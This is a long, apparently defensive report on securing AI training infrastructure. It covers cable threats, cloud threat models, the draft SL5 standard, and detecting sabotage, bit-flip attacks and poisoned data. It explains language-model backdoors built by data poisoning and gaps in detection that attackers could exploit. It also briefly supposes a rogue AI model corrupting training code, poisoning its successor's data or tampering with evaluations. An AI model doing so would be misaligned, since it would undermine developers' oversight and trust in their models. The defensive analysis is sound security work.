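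The threat may be meant mainly to deter. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that Tehran wanted Gulf governments and company executives to worry about their investments and put pressure on President Trump. But Iran had already struck Amazon's data centers in March, so companies can't dismiss the threat.

Less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz, so cutting the cables there would hardly affect the world as a whole. It would be far more serious for Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, whose internet connections depend entirely on those cables, according to LB.ua. The Red Sea is a larger target. TeleGeography estimates that its cables provide more than 90 percent of the data capacity between Europe and Asia but account for only about 3 percent of international demand worldwide.

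A cable attack could make a later strike on a data center much more damaging. If Iran had cut the cables first, many of Amazon's customers in Bahrain might not have been able to move their data out in time. Operators in the Gulf therefore need to copy checkpoints abroad routinely, before a crisis starts.

### Protection zones, patrols and repair ships

Australia is the usual model for keeping ships away from cables. Its communications regulator has declared three protection zones around the country's most important cables, two off Sydney and one off Perth. The law bans or restricts anchoring, bottom trawling, dredging and similar activities inside the zones, and damaging a cable there is punishable by up to ten years in prison. The zones appear on nautical charts, so a careful captain knows where not to anchor.

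Like the proposed American drone zones, protection zones around cables work best against people who want to obey the law. If a zone extended one nautical mile on either side of a cable, a ship heading straight for the cable at 10 knots would reach it six minutes after entering. That leaves time for a radio warning but rarely for a patrol boat to arrive. States also have much less power over foreign ships beyond their territorial waters, which end 12 nautical miles from shore. A zone does help show intent, since a captain who ignores repeated warnings can't easily claim ignorance.

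Patrols can stop vessels that would ignore a boundary on a chart. In spring 2026, Britain, Norway and the United States tracked Russian vessels near Svalbard, where deep-sea submersibles were practicing the use of a weapon against cables. The allies prevented them from completing the exercise, according to two Western officials who spoke to Reuters for MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). The account comes from one side and doesn't name the officials. The operation would be hard to repeat everywhere, because three countries concentrated on one group of vessels, while the world's cables cover more than a million kilometers.

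Repair capacity limits the harm when patrols fail to prevent a cable cut. It depends on a fleet of about 22 repair ships, according to Nikolich and Gallo. A ship has to load spare cable, sail to the break, lift both ends from the seabed and splice in a new piece. Repairs took under two weeks after two cuts in the Baltic in November 2024, but the Matsu Islands waited about 50 days in 2023.

When several cables are cut at once, some must wait for a repair ship. If one ship needed two weeks for each of the six Hormuz cables, it would restore the first after two weeks and the last after twelve. This assumes that the ship can operate safely in the area, which specialized vessels have been unable to do since the war began. The 2Africa cable project, whose backers include Meta, has suspended its expansion there.

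Companies and governments are therefore looking for other routes. Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million on submarine and land connections in the Middle East by 2030. In September, Iraq and the Qatari company Ooredoo agreed to carry data from the Gulf to Europe across Iraq. Land cables are easier to dig up than submarine cables, but repair crews can reach them by truck.

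## Threat models for compute hosted in a cloud

Many AI labs train on clusters that another company owns. These labs can't choose the guards, inspect the wiring or decide who enters the data halls, so they have to work out how far to rely on those who can. They do this with a threat model, which sets out what needs protection, from whom, which routes an attack could take, and which people and equipment the lab trusts.

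### A lab that rents 50,000 accelerators

Suppose a lab rents 50,000 accelerators from a cloud provider for six months at $3 per accelerator per hour, or $3.6 million a day. The provider leases the building from a property company and buys its accelerators from a chip maker.

The lab wants to keep the training run going and stop anyone from altering its code, data or checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, so it needs protection from theft too. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart warns that leaked technical secrets also expose a company to better-informed sabotage.

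The lab also has to decide which attackers it will try to stop. It might aim for SL3 on RAND's scale (criminal syndicates and insiders) at first and prepare for state attackers later.

A lab that uses a cloud provider's data center instead of its own has to trust the provider's employees and software, the landlord, and perhaps other customers, in addition to its own staff and suppliers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want privacy, model owners want protection from theft and sabotage, and operators have to defend the site against malicious code from their tenants.

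The table lists six routes to the lab's training run.

| Route | Possible sabotage | Who can see it | Who must fix it | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other tenants | Slow the run, crash a shared machine or alter data on it | The provider; the lab notices slow or failed jobs | The provider, using the chip maker's patches | Machines that no other customer uses |
| The lab's stolen credentials | Delete machines and checkpoints, change code or data | The lab, in its account logs | The lab | Short-lived credentials, two approvals for deletion |
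| The provider's control plane | Shut down, erase or misconfigure the whole cluster | The provider; the lab notices only the effects | The provider | A separate management network, limits on each command |
| Staff of the provider or building owner | Unplug, damage or swap equipment, misuse administrator access | Their employer | Their employer | Background checks, two-person access |
| Firmware and management controllers | Disable servers for good, or keep hidden control of them | Often nobody without special checks | The firmware's author, the server maker, then the provider | Signed firmware, checks between tenants |
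| Hardware supply chain | Install a hidden fault or back door | Often nobody until it acts | The manufacturer | Inspection, testing, a second supplier |

### Neighbors on the same machine

Cloud providers often divide a server among several customers. Each customer's programs run in a container, a software enclosure meant to give them access only to their own files and share of the machine. A program that escapes its container may be able to alter another customer's work or crash the server. A hostile customer can also do harm without escaping, for example by overloading a shared network. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which deliberately induced errors in a GPU's memory made AI models much less accurate.

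In July 2025 Nvidia disclosed a flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* quotes Nvidia's advisory, which lists data tampering and denial of service among the possible effects. A year later the same software needed another patch. Red Hat opened its bug report, *CVE-2026-24260 NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2026), on July 1. On its page *CVE-2026-24260*, Red Hat warns that an attacker might run code, gain greater privileges and tamper with data. Red Hat offers no workaround, so customers have to install the fixed version.

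A lab that rents 50,000 accelerators would probably have the machines to itself, which removes the risk from other tenants on the same server. Malicious code in the lab's own software could still exploit a container flaw. Guo and Tomlinson recount that in December 2022 attackers slipped a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, a popular framework for training models.

Installing a patch usually means interrupting the job. Stopping the whole cluster for an hour would waste $150,000 in rent, which is a small cost for fixing a severe flaw. An operator could avoid the extra interruption by patching each server only when it breaks down, but this would be slow. At the failure rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimated for Meta, about 40 of the lab's accelerators would fail each day. With eight accelerators per server, reaching all 6,250 servers would take more than five months,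 even if none failed twice.

### Stolen credentials

An intruder who steals an administrator's credentials can issue commands without exploiting a flaw in the cloud, because the provider's software will treat them as the customer's own. In 2014 an intruder got into the Amazon cloud account of Code Spaces, a company that stored software code, and deleted most of its data and backups, and the company closed.

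The lab is mostly responsible for blocking this route. Credentials that expire after an hour are less useful to a thief, and physical security keys make passwords harder to exploit. The lab can require two people to approve deleting a checkpoint and can delay the deletion by several days. At least one copy of the checkpoint should be in a separate account that the training administrators can't change.

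Guo and Tomlinson recommend a zero-trust design, which continuously checks every user, device and program, including those already inside the network. This limits how far an intruder can get with one stolen credential. The design can't distinguish an administrator from a thief who has everything that administrator uses to log in, so deletion needs a second person's approval.

### The control plane and the people who run it

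The control plane can create and delete machines for every customer, so a mistake or break-in there can do much more damage than one on a single server. In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Someone had left a setting blank when creating it, and the software deleted it automatically a year later. Members couldn't use their online accounts for about a week. A saboteur who controlled the same software could have deleted the private cloud deliberately.

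A training cluster's software schedules jobs, updates firmware and configures the network between accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends classing the management network as "Tier-0", the category for systems that can control all the others. This network should be separate from the ordinary one, and administrators should reach it only through a few closely monitored connections.

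A provider's software can also limit how many of a customer's servers a single command can change at once. With a 1 percent limit, a hostile command could affect about 62 of the lab's 6,250 servers. That might still stop a synchronous run, but the other servers and their data would survive. Emergency work needs exceptions to the limit, which a second person should have to approve.

The provider's technicians have good reason to be near the machines, since several dozen parts may need attention each day. The provider can forbid anyone to work alone, match every entry to a repair order, and record which parts come in and out. The building owner's staff need similar controls because they can enter the electrical and cooling rooms.

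The lab usually can't vet these people itself, but it can require the provider to do so in its contract. It can also ask for logs of every action the provider's administrators take on its machines, and send an auditor. A provider with many customers may refuse some of these terms, but a lab renting 50,000 accelerators has more bargaining power than most.

### Firmware and management controllers

Firmware is the software stored inside a device that starts it up and controls its basic functions. It runs below the operating system and can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Most servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart, monitor and repair the machine remotely. A BMC works even when the server's main system is down, and it can install new firmware.

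In March 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in the BMC software that AMI supplies to server makers. The flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, could let an attacker control the server remotely, alter its firmware or permanently disable parts of its motherboard. SecurityWeek reported that attackers were exploiting it by late June and that CISA urged federal agencies to install the patch by July 17.

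Patches can also fail. Heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* describes two flaws that the security firm Binarly found in Supermicro's BMCs in 2025, one of which existed because an earlier patch was incomplete. Attackers could use the flaws to install altered firmware and keep permanent control of the machine. Supermicro said it had found no evidence of attacks.

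Disabling thousands of motherboards would be much more useful to a saboteur than crashing thousands of programs, because the provider can restart a program in minutes but would have to repair or replace the boards. The AMI and Supermicro reports are evidence that such damage is possible, but they don't describe an attack on a training cluster.

Renting whole servers protects the lab from other customers on the same machine but gives every customer deeper access to the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a customer with full access to a server might be able to implant malicious code in its firmware. The next customer could then receive a machine that the previous one still controls. Wiping the disks doesn't remove this code, so between rentals the provider has to compare all the firmware with approved copies and reinstall any that doesn't match.

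### Hardware tampering before delivery

Accelerators and servers, like power equipment, can arrive already compromised. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, partly because demand has pushed manufacturers to work quickly. Buyers have few alternative suppliers, which gives them less leverage to demand stricter security.

Testing a sample of the hardware is useful but limited. If k of N accelerators have been altered and an inspector checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

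P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)<sup>k</sup>

If an attacker has altered 100 of the lab's 50,000 accelerators, an inspector who checks 500 has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the attacker has altered only 10, the chance falls to just under 10 percent. The calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes an altered chip, which may be optimistic if a state designed the change.

Sampling works best for catching counterfeits and widespread tampering. To guard against a few altered chips, the operator needs protections that work after installation, such as spare machines and checks on the results. A second supplier also helps, provided both suppliers don't buy the same component from the same factory.

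### Where responsibility falls

Cloud companies usually describe security as a shared responsibility. The provider secures the hardware and the software that runs the cloud, while the customer secures its own accounts, programs and data. A rented training cluster involves at least four companies, each with a different view of what is happening.

| Company | Responsible for | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
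| Lab | Accounts, code, training data, checkpoints | Firmware, management network, who enters the halls |
| Cloud provider | Servers, networks, control plane, its own staff | Whether the lab intended a valid command |
| Building owner | Doors, guards, and often power and cooling | What the servers are doing |
| Chip maker | Accelerator design, firmware and drivers | How each customer installs and uses them |

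Suppose someone interferes with the cooling of one data hall. The building owner sees a valve in an odd position, the cloud provider sees warm accelerators, and the lab sees each training step take 5 percent longer. Each of these could be an ordinary fault, so the companies are unlikely to suspect sabotage unless they compare records.

Repairs can also be slow because several companies share the work. To fix a flaw in a BMC, the software's developer has to write a patch, the server maker has to adapt and test it, the cloud provider has to install it, and the lab may have to pause its training run. If these steps take two weeks, four weeks, one week and three days, the machines remain exposed for more than seven weeks, even though no single company takes longer than four. IAPS lists vulnerabilities whose defense is split among several vendors and providers as one of the areas that most urgently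 need work.

A contract can close some of the gaps by setting a deadline for installing patches for serious flaws, requiring both companies to share logs after an unexplained failure, and naming the person who may stop the run. The lab and the provider also need to agree on what counts as an incident. The Foundation for American Innovation found no common vocabulary for events such as the manipulation of a checkpoint or the sabotage of a training run. It recommends defining these events and preparing a response to each.

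Close monitoring would help, but security tools built for office networks may not keep up with the traffic between accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that the networks connecting the accelerators have no points where this traffic can be inspected. Operators therefore have to rely more on control plane logs and on measurements from the machines.

### What confidential computing can prove

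Confidential computing reduces how much the lab has to trust the provider. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. In confidential computing, the processor decrypts and works on the data only inside a protected area that other software, including the provider's, can't read or alter.

The lab first needs proof that the protected area is genuine. This proof is called attestation. As an accelerator starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware and combines it with those before:

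m<sub>new</sub> = H(m<sub>old</sub> ‖ code)

Here ‖ means that the two inputs are joined end to end, and H is a function that turns them into a short number. Changing even one bit of the code almost certainly changes the final result, m. The accelerator then signs m, along with a random number r that the lab has just sent, using a secret key k stored in the chip:

s = Sign<sub>k</sub>(m, r)

The lab uses the chip maker's certificate to check the signature and compares the firmware measurement m with the value for approved firmware. The random number keeps an attacker from replaying an old answer. If everything matches, the lab sends the key that decrypts its data. An accelerator with altered firmware would fail the check and never receive the key.

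Encryption and attestation don't guarantee availability. Someone who controls the power, cooling or network can still stop the machine, and someone who can't read a checkpoint can still delete it. Attestation can also cause a job to fail. If the provider installs a firmware update before the lab has approved its fingerprint, thousands of healthy accelerators won't receive the decryption key.

Another limit of confidential computing is that the threat models for commercial products exclude physical attacks, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Manufacturers therefore don't promise to stop a technician who has the right equipment and enough time alone with a server, so confidential computing can't replace guards and two-person access.

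An accelerator's protection may also depend on other parts of the machine. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation and code checking on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's main processor. A serious flaw there could weaken the accelerator's protection too. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not rely on trusting the main processor, but labs can't rent it as a product.

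Attestation also proves only which code started, and approved code may still have a bug or train on poisoned data. Confidential computing does very little to stop a saboteur from switching the cluster off, but it is still well worth having on a rented cluster because it makes quiet tampering by the provider's software or remote administrators much harder.

### The draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes a state adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

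Under the draft, models are developed and trained on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weight enclaves that hold the most sensitive models run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which protects against theft but not sabotage. It doesn't set a speed, but at 1 megabit per second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about 185 days.

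The rules for staff do more to prevent sabotage. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter secure areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the models. The company repeats its background checks every 13 months for staff with the highest clearance and every 18 months for those with the lowest.

The secure areas follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. The rooms are shielded against radio signals, wireless devices are banned, and there are generally no windows. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the staff store sensitive material. A saboteur with a hammer could do a lot of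 damage in that time, which is another reason for the two-person rule.

Suppliers have to meet security requirements and pass them on to their subcontractors. The lab inspects critical components, including by X-ray, and tests a sample of accelerators to check that they reject unsigned firmware. It has to discuss the security features it needs with chip makers during chip design, because such features take years to develop.

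An ordinary cloud region could hardly meet these rules. The provider's control plane usually connects to outside networks, and its technicians would need the lab's highest clearance or a constant escort. A provider would probably have to build a separate site with its own staff and management software, so the lab would lose much of the flexibility that makes renting attractive.

### The cost in research speed

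Thiergart and colleagues want to preserve the speed of research but don't estimate how much their rules would reduce it. The most obvious obstacle is that researchers can't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. If testing and signing took two hours, a researcher who needed each result before making the next change could try four changes in an eight-hour day, compared with 48 in an interactive session at ten minutes per change.

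The draft lets researchers and AI models avoid this delay for experimental code, which they may run in confined environments outside the enclaves, but the most sensitive models must be trained and fine-tuned inside them. Strict protection of integrity can therefore reduce availability. If a run crashes inside an enclave and the repair waits two hours for approval, the lab in the example wastes $300,000 in rent.

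Outside data creates another bottleneck because it has to stay in an isolated area while software screens it for malicious content and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no known screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers, so a lab would face the delay without getting reliable protection.

Security and speed are easier to reconcile once a model is finished and its software changes less often. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special sites for inference (the use of a trained model), which would have strict internal divisions, one-way data connections and software with mathematically proven key properties. RAND believes these sites could be built with existing technology. The proposal is aimed at confidentiality and integrity, and it doesn't solve the problem of training a model under the same restrictions.

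### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 and expect to revise it significantly. The SL5 Task Force does not appear to have released a later version. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It leaves many ordinary security controls to later editions, so a company that followed every rule in it would still not reach SL5.

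It is unclear whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, or whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this provides compared with government approval. The security chief has an incentive to certify the rooms when the company is losing $3.6 million a day.

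An especially important open question for protecting against sabotage is how far to separate the power, cooling and fire protection of different secure areas, because losing a shared cooling plant could stop several areas at once.

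## Tampering with a training run, and telling it from ordinary failure

Sabotage can pass for a breakdown more easily on a cluster that breaks down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta's report on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), attributes about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant intervention by engineers.

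Salpekar and colleagues more recently reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run's rate was about 3.8, based on eight GPUs per server, so individual servers had become more reliable. But the newer cluster was twice as large, so it stopped more often, about once every 2.6 hours.

Meta's engineers left only seven of that job's 678 interruptions unexplained, but their categories describe what failed, not whether somebody made it fail. They counted 38 system reboots and 36 faults in network switches or cables, and a person could cause either deliberately. Meta's diagnostic software identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time when engineers injected about 1,500 failures to test it, but it can't distinguish a worn part from a sabotaged one.

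Some faults are harder to notice. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in training, describes jobs that hang without an obvious alert and others that only slow down. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat. A saboteur who slowed the run by a similar amount could easily escape notice.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one interruption in 10,000 is sabotage. The true rate is unknown, but this figure shows the difficulty. A detector raises the alarm for 99 percent of sabotage and for 1 percent of ordinary failures. The chance that an alarm is right is:

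P(sabotage | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01

In other words, 10,000 interruptions produce one real alarm and about 100 false ones. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, which comes to 10,000 interruptions in 125 days. Security staff would face a false alarm on most days and a real attack about once every four months. They would probably stop taking the alarms seriously well before the first real attack.

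A better detector helps only if it raises fewer false alarms. Catching 100 percent of sabotage instead of 99 percent would make almost no difference, but cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would make an alarm right about half the time. Even with a 1 percent false alarm rate, an alarm would be right about half the time if one interruption in 100 were sabotage. An operator that has just received a credible threat, or whose country is at war, should therefore take the same alarm more seriously.

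Even cryptographic checks give false alarms. Nvidia warns in an advisory that some of its Hopper GPUs may fail attestation after a legitimate repair to their memory. The repair changes the measurements that the check relies on, and older drivers don't recognize the new values.

### Combining door, power, network and job logs

Several weak signals together can be much more convincing than one good detector. The calculation is easiest with odds. For each signal, let L be the share of sabotage cases that show it divided by the share of ordinary failures that show it. If the signals are independent, then:

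odds after = odds before × L<sub>1</sub> × L<sub>2</sub> × … × L<sub>n</sub>

The shares in this table are invented for illustration. A real operator would have to estimate them from its own records and from exercises.

| Signal near the time of the interruption | Share of sabotage | Share of ordinary failures | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door log: someone entered without a repair order | 40% | 1% | 40 |
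| Power log: a breaker opened without an overload | 30% | 0.5% | 60 |
| Network log: an administrator logged in from an unfamiliar computer | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| Job log: servers with no shared equipment failed together | 60% | 3% | 20 |

The probability of sabotage starts at 0.01 percent. An unexplained entry alone raises it to 0.4 percent, which hardly justifies an urgent response. If unrelated servers also failed together, the probability rises to about 7 percent. Adding an unfamiliar login raises it to 67 percent, and all four signals together raise it to 99 percent.

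The multiplication gives a badly wrong answer if the signals have a common innocent cause. A technician responding to an urgent electrical fault might produce all four signals by entering without a repair order, opening a breaker, logging in from a maintenance laptop and shutting down several servers. Calling the shift manager would settle most such cases.

If all the logs sit on one server, an intruder who controls it can delete or invent entries in any of them, so each log needs a copy that its own administrators can't change. The clocks that timestamp the logs also have to agree. If one is five minutes slow, a door opening recorded at 2:10 and a server failure recorded at 2:11 may be unconnected.

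Patterns over weeks can reveal sabotage that wouldn't be evident from a single failure. A defective machine tends to fail repeatedly, as the seven machines behind Meta's numerical errors did. Wear wouldn't explain failures that occurred on different machines but always during one employee's shifts.

### Wrong results that raise no error

Tampering is more dangerous when it doesn't stop the run. Faulty hardware can also corrupt a run without stopping it, when an accelerator returns a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of how faulty GPUs affect training, reports that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and that Google estimated it happened every week or two during Gemini's training. The study also reports that heavy training loads can expose defects that factory tests missed.

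Numerical errors and silent corruption caused 5.5 percent of the interruptions in Meta's later job, compared with 1.4 percent for silent corruption in the Llama 3 run. The categories may not match exactly, and engineers may have become better at finding these errors. Neither figure includes undetected corruption.

In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers found the faulty machine by working out which server held those parameters. A saboteur would presumably choose errors too small to stand out like this.

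Small errors do more harm if they all point the same way. Suppose faulty arithmetic adds an error of size e to one parameter's gradient at every step. If the sign of the error is random, the errors partly cancel, and their sum after T steps is typically about e√T. If the sign is always the same, the sum is eT. After 10,000 steps, that is about 100e for the random errors and 10,000e for the systematic ones. Later gradients correct some of the resulting drift in the parameter, but only where it makes the model worse on its training data.

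### Flipping bits deliberately

An attacker can also cause memory errors deliberately. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program rapidly accesses some memory cells to disturb their neighbors until a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced eight such bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, with its error correction switched off. They then used single flips to alter five image recognition models. In the worst case for each model, accuracy fell from as much as 80 percent to below 0.5 percent.

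One flipped bit can do so much damage because, in the 16-bit format that these models used, a few bits hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Of the four flips that the researchers tested, two destroyed the models' accuracy. The other two changed only digits after the first and had almost no effect.

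The experiment is only weak evidence of a danger to training clusters. The researchers attacked finished models, not a training run. Their program also had to share a GPU with the victim's, so a lab that has whole servers to itself is much less exposed. They found no bit flips on an A100, a data center GPU with a different type of memory, but couldn't determine why.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rowhammer attack on the A6000 that overcomes error correction, which had been the main defense. Error correction repairs one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but three can look like one, in which case the "OK" data it returns is wrong. With error correction switched on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. After enough of these errors, the GPU qualifies for return to the manufacturer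 as defective, so an operator might mistake an attack for a worn-out part.

Nvidia issued a security notice on August 21, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a network of research computing centers, advises its members to list their GPUs by memory type, deal with shared machines first and confirm that error correction is on. This is still good advice, since single bit flips are far more common than multiple ones. In the earlier experiment, error correction slowed machine learning by 3 to 10 percent on the A6000.

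### Poisoned data and altered code

An attacker can poison training data without access to the cluster. Labs collect much of their data from the internet, so the attacker can publish harmful documents and wait for a lab to collect them. The aim may be a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised all the models tested to a similar degree, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder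 to poison. The experiments tested a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up only one or two tokens in every million, so people reading random samples would be unlikely to find them. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the full dataset contains 260 million documents. A team that read a million of them at random would have about a 62 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would still have to recognize it.

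It is unclear whether the result holds for the largest frontier models, which have many times more than 13 billion parameters. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code might also need more examples than one that makes it produce gibberish, and later training might weaken the backdoor. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to rely on a dataset's size for protection, especially since automated screening is unreliable against sophisticated attackers.

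Insiders have more ways to tamper. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that a rogue employee or AI model could corrupt the training code or poison the data that one model produces to train the next. They add that such changes could build up over time and be hard to detect. Insiders might also tamper with the evaluations. If the same person can change both the training data and the tests, a damaged model may pass.

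### Stuxnet and fast16

No public case shows a state corrupting an AI training run, but states have probably tampered with both physical processes and calculations before. In the Stuxnet attack, false readings helped hide the damage to Iran's centrifuges. The machines also often broke down without sabotage, so the staff had innocent explanations for the failures.

The malware fast16 is a closer precedent because it changed the results of calculations. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis, dates the malware's main components to 2005. The malware altered engineering software as the computer loaded it, without changing the files on disk, and spread to other computers on the same network. SentinelOne notes that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the tampering, but a second computer that was also infected could have given the same wrong answer.

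Symantec's *Fast16* reports that the malware targeted simulations of nuclear detonations run in two programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. It lowered the calculated pressures, but only in full-scale simulations and only once the simulated material became as dense as uranium does inside an imploding weapon. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the likely target was Iran, and the false results would have made engineers think the pressure in the core was too low.

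SentinelOne described the errors as small and systematic, but Symantec's later analysis found that some values fell to 10 percent of the true figure or less. An expert might have noticed errors that large. The attackers added support for an older version of the software after a newer one, which Symantec sees as a hint that a suspicious user may have gone back to the older one. Neither security company knows how much the malware delayed any weapon.

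Fast16 stayed inactive during small simulations, which is the most useful detail for an AI lab. Labs often test new code on a small model before a large run. Malware designed like fast16 would stay inactive during that test and corrupt only the large run. The lab might also find the damage harder to recognize than a weapons designer would, because no physical theory predicts exactly how good a new model should be.

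### Hashes, signatures and loss monitoring

No single check covers data, code, checkpoints and arithmetic.

| What the attacker alters | Hashes and signatures | Loss monitoring | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data before approval | Miss it | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| Data after approval | Catch it | Catches large effects | Catches it if the rerun uses the approved copy |
| Code after approval | Catch it in stored files | Catches large effects | Catches it if the rerun uses the approved code |
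| A stored checkpoint | Catch it | Catches large effects | Catches it if the rerun starts from an earlier checkpoint |
| Arithmetic during the run | Miss it | Catches large effects | Catches it if the rerun doesn't share the fault |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, like the one that attestation takes of an accelerator's firmware. The lab can compute the hash of every data file when it approves the dataset, keep a list of the hashes on a separate system, and have the cluster check each file against the list before using it. A digital signature on the list proves that someone with the right secret key approved it. The list should also fix the order of the files, because an attacker could influence training by skipping or repeating files without changing them.

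Hashing a checkpoint takes little time if many servers share the work. If 1,000 servers split a 14-terabyte checkpoint, each would hash 14 gigabytes, which might take 10 to 30 seconds. The operator can then tell before a restart whether anyone has changed the stored copy.

A second person needs to review code before the lab signs it. The lab can also build the program on two separate machines and compare the results, in case one machine inserts something that wasn't in the reviewed code. Signing the stored program isn't enough against malware like fast16, which made its changes in memory. Symantec therefore recommends blocking unapproved programs and regularly checking computers for unfamiliar drivers, the low-level software that fast16 used.

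A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the lab approved it. If the 250 poisoned documents were in the dataset when the lab approved it, their hashes will match on every check. An insider with the signing key can also give an altered file a valid signature. To judge whether data are harmless, the lab has to look at their content and origin.

Engineers also watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. It normally falls slowly, so a sudden jump suggests a fault. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on hidden network failures, reports that ByteDance's software looks for fivefold spikes in the loss or the size of the gradients, but such a spike appears only after the corruption has begun.

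The same paper reports 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones at ByteDance in three months, so more than one in eight gave no clear error. It attributes these to a run on 9,600 GPUs, but that would mean a failure every three minutes, roughly 100 times the Llama 3 rate per GPU. The count probably covers many other jobs too.

Loss monitoring is almost useless for detecting a well-made backdoor. One or two poisoned tokens in a million barely change the average loss, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Testers can try suspicious phrases on the finished model, but they can't test every possible trigger.

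### Recomputing a sample of steps

The most direct test of the arithmetic is to do it again on other machines. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of the training steps and the operator rechecks k steps at random, the chance of catching at least one altered step is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

Rechecking randomly chosen training steps can catch an attacker who alters only some of them. For a 95 percent chance of catching the attacker, the number of steps rechecked has to be about 3 divided by the fraction altered. If the attacker alters one step in 1,000, that means about 3,000 checks. In a run of a million steps at 20 seconds each, those checks would take the whole cluster about 17 hours, or 0.3 percent of the run. If the attacker alters one step in 10,000, the same confidence takes about 30,000 checks, and 3,000 would give only a 26 percent chance. A machine that corrupts every step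 is much easier to catch, because one full recheck of any step is enough.

The operator should choose which steps to check at random, after those steps have finished, so that nobody can behave well only when a check is due. Each check takes more computing time than the chosen step alone, because a rerun has to start from a saved checkpoint. If the cluster saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, reaching a randomly chosen step takes about 50 steps on average. For 3,000 checks, the reruns would take about 15 percent of the original computing time.

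Rechecking 30 complete intervals of 100 steps also covers 3,000 steps but takes much less work. If the altered steps are scattered at random, it gives the same 95 percent chance of detection. If all 1,000 altered steps fall within 10 of the run's 10,000 intervals, the chance drops to about 3 percent. Checking complete intervals is therefore a good way to find faulty hardware, but it is likely to miss an attacker who works in short bursts.

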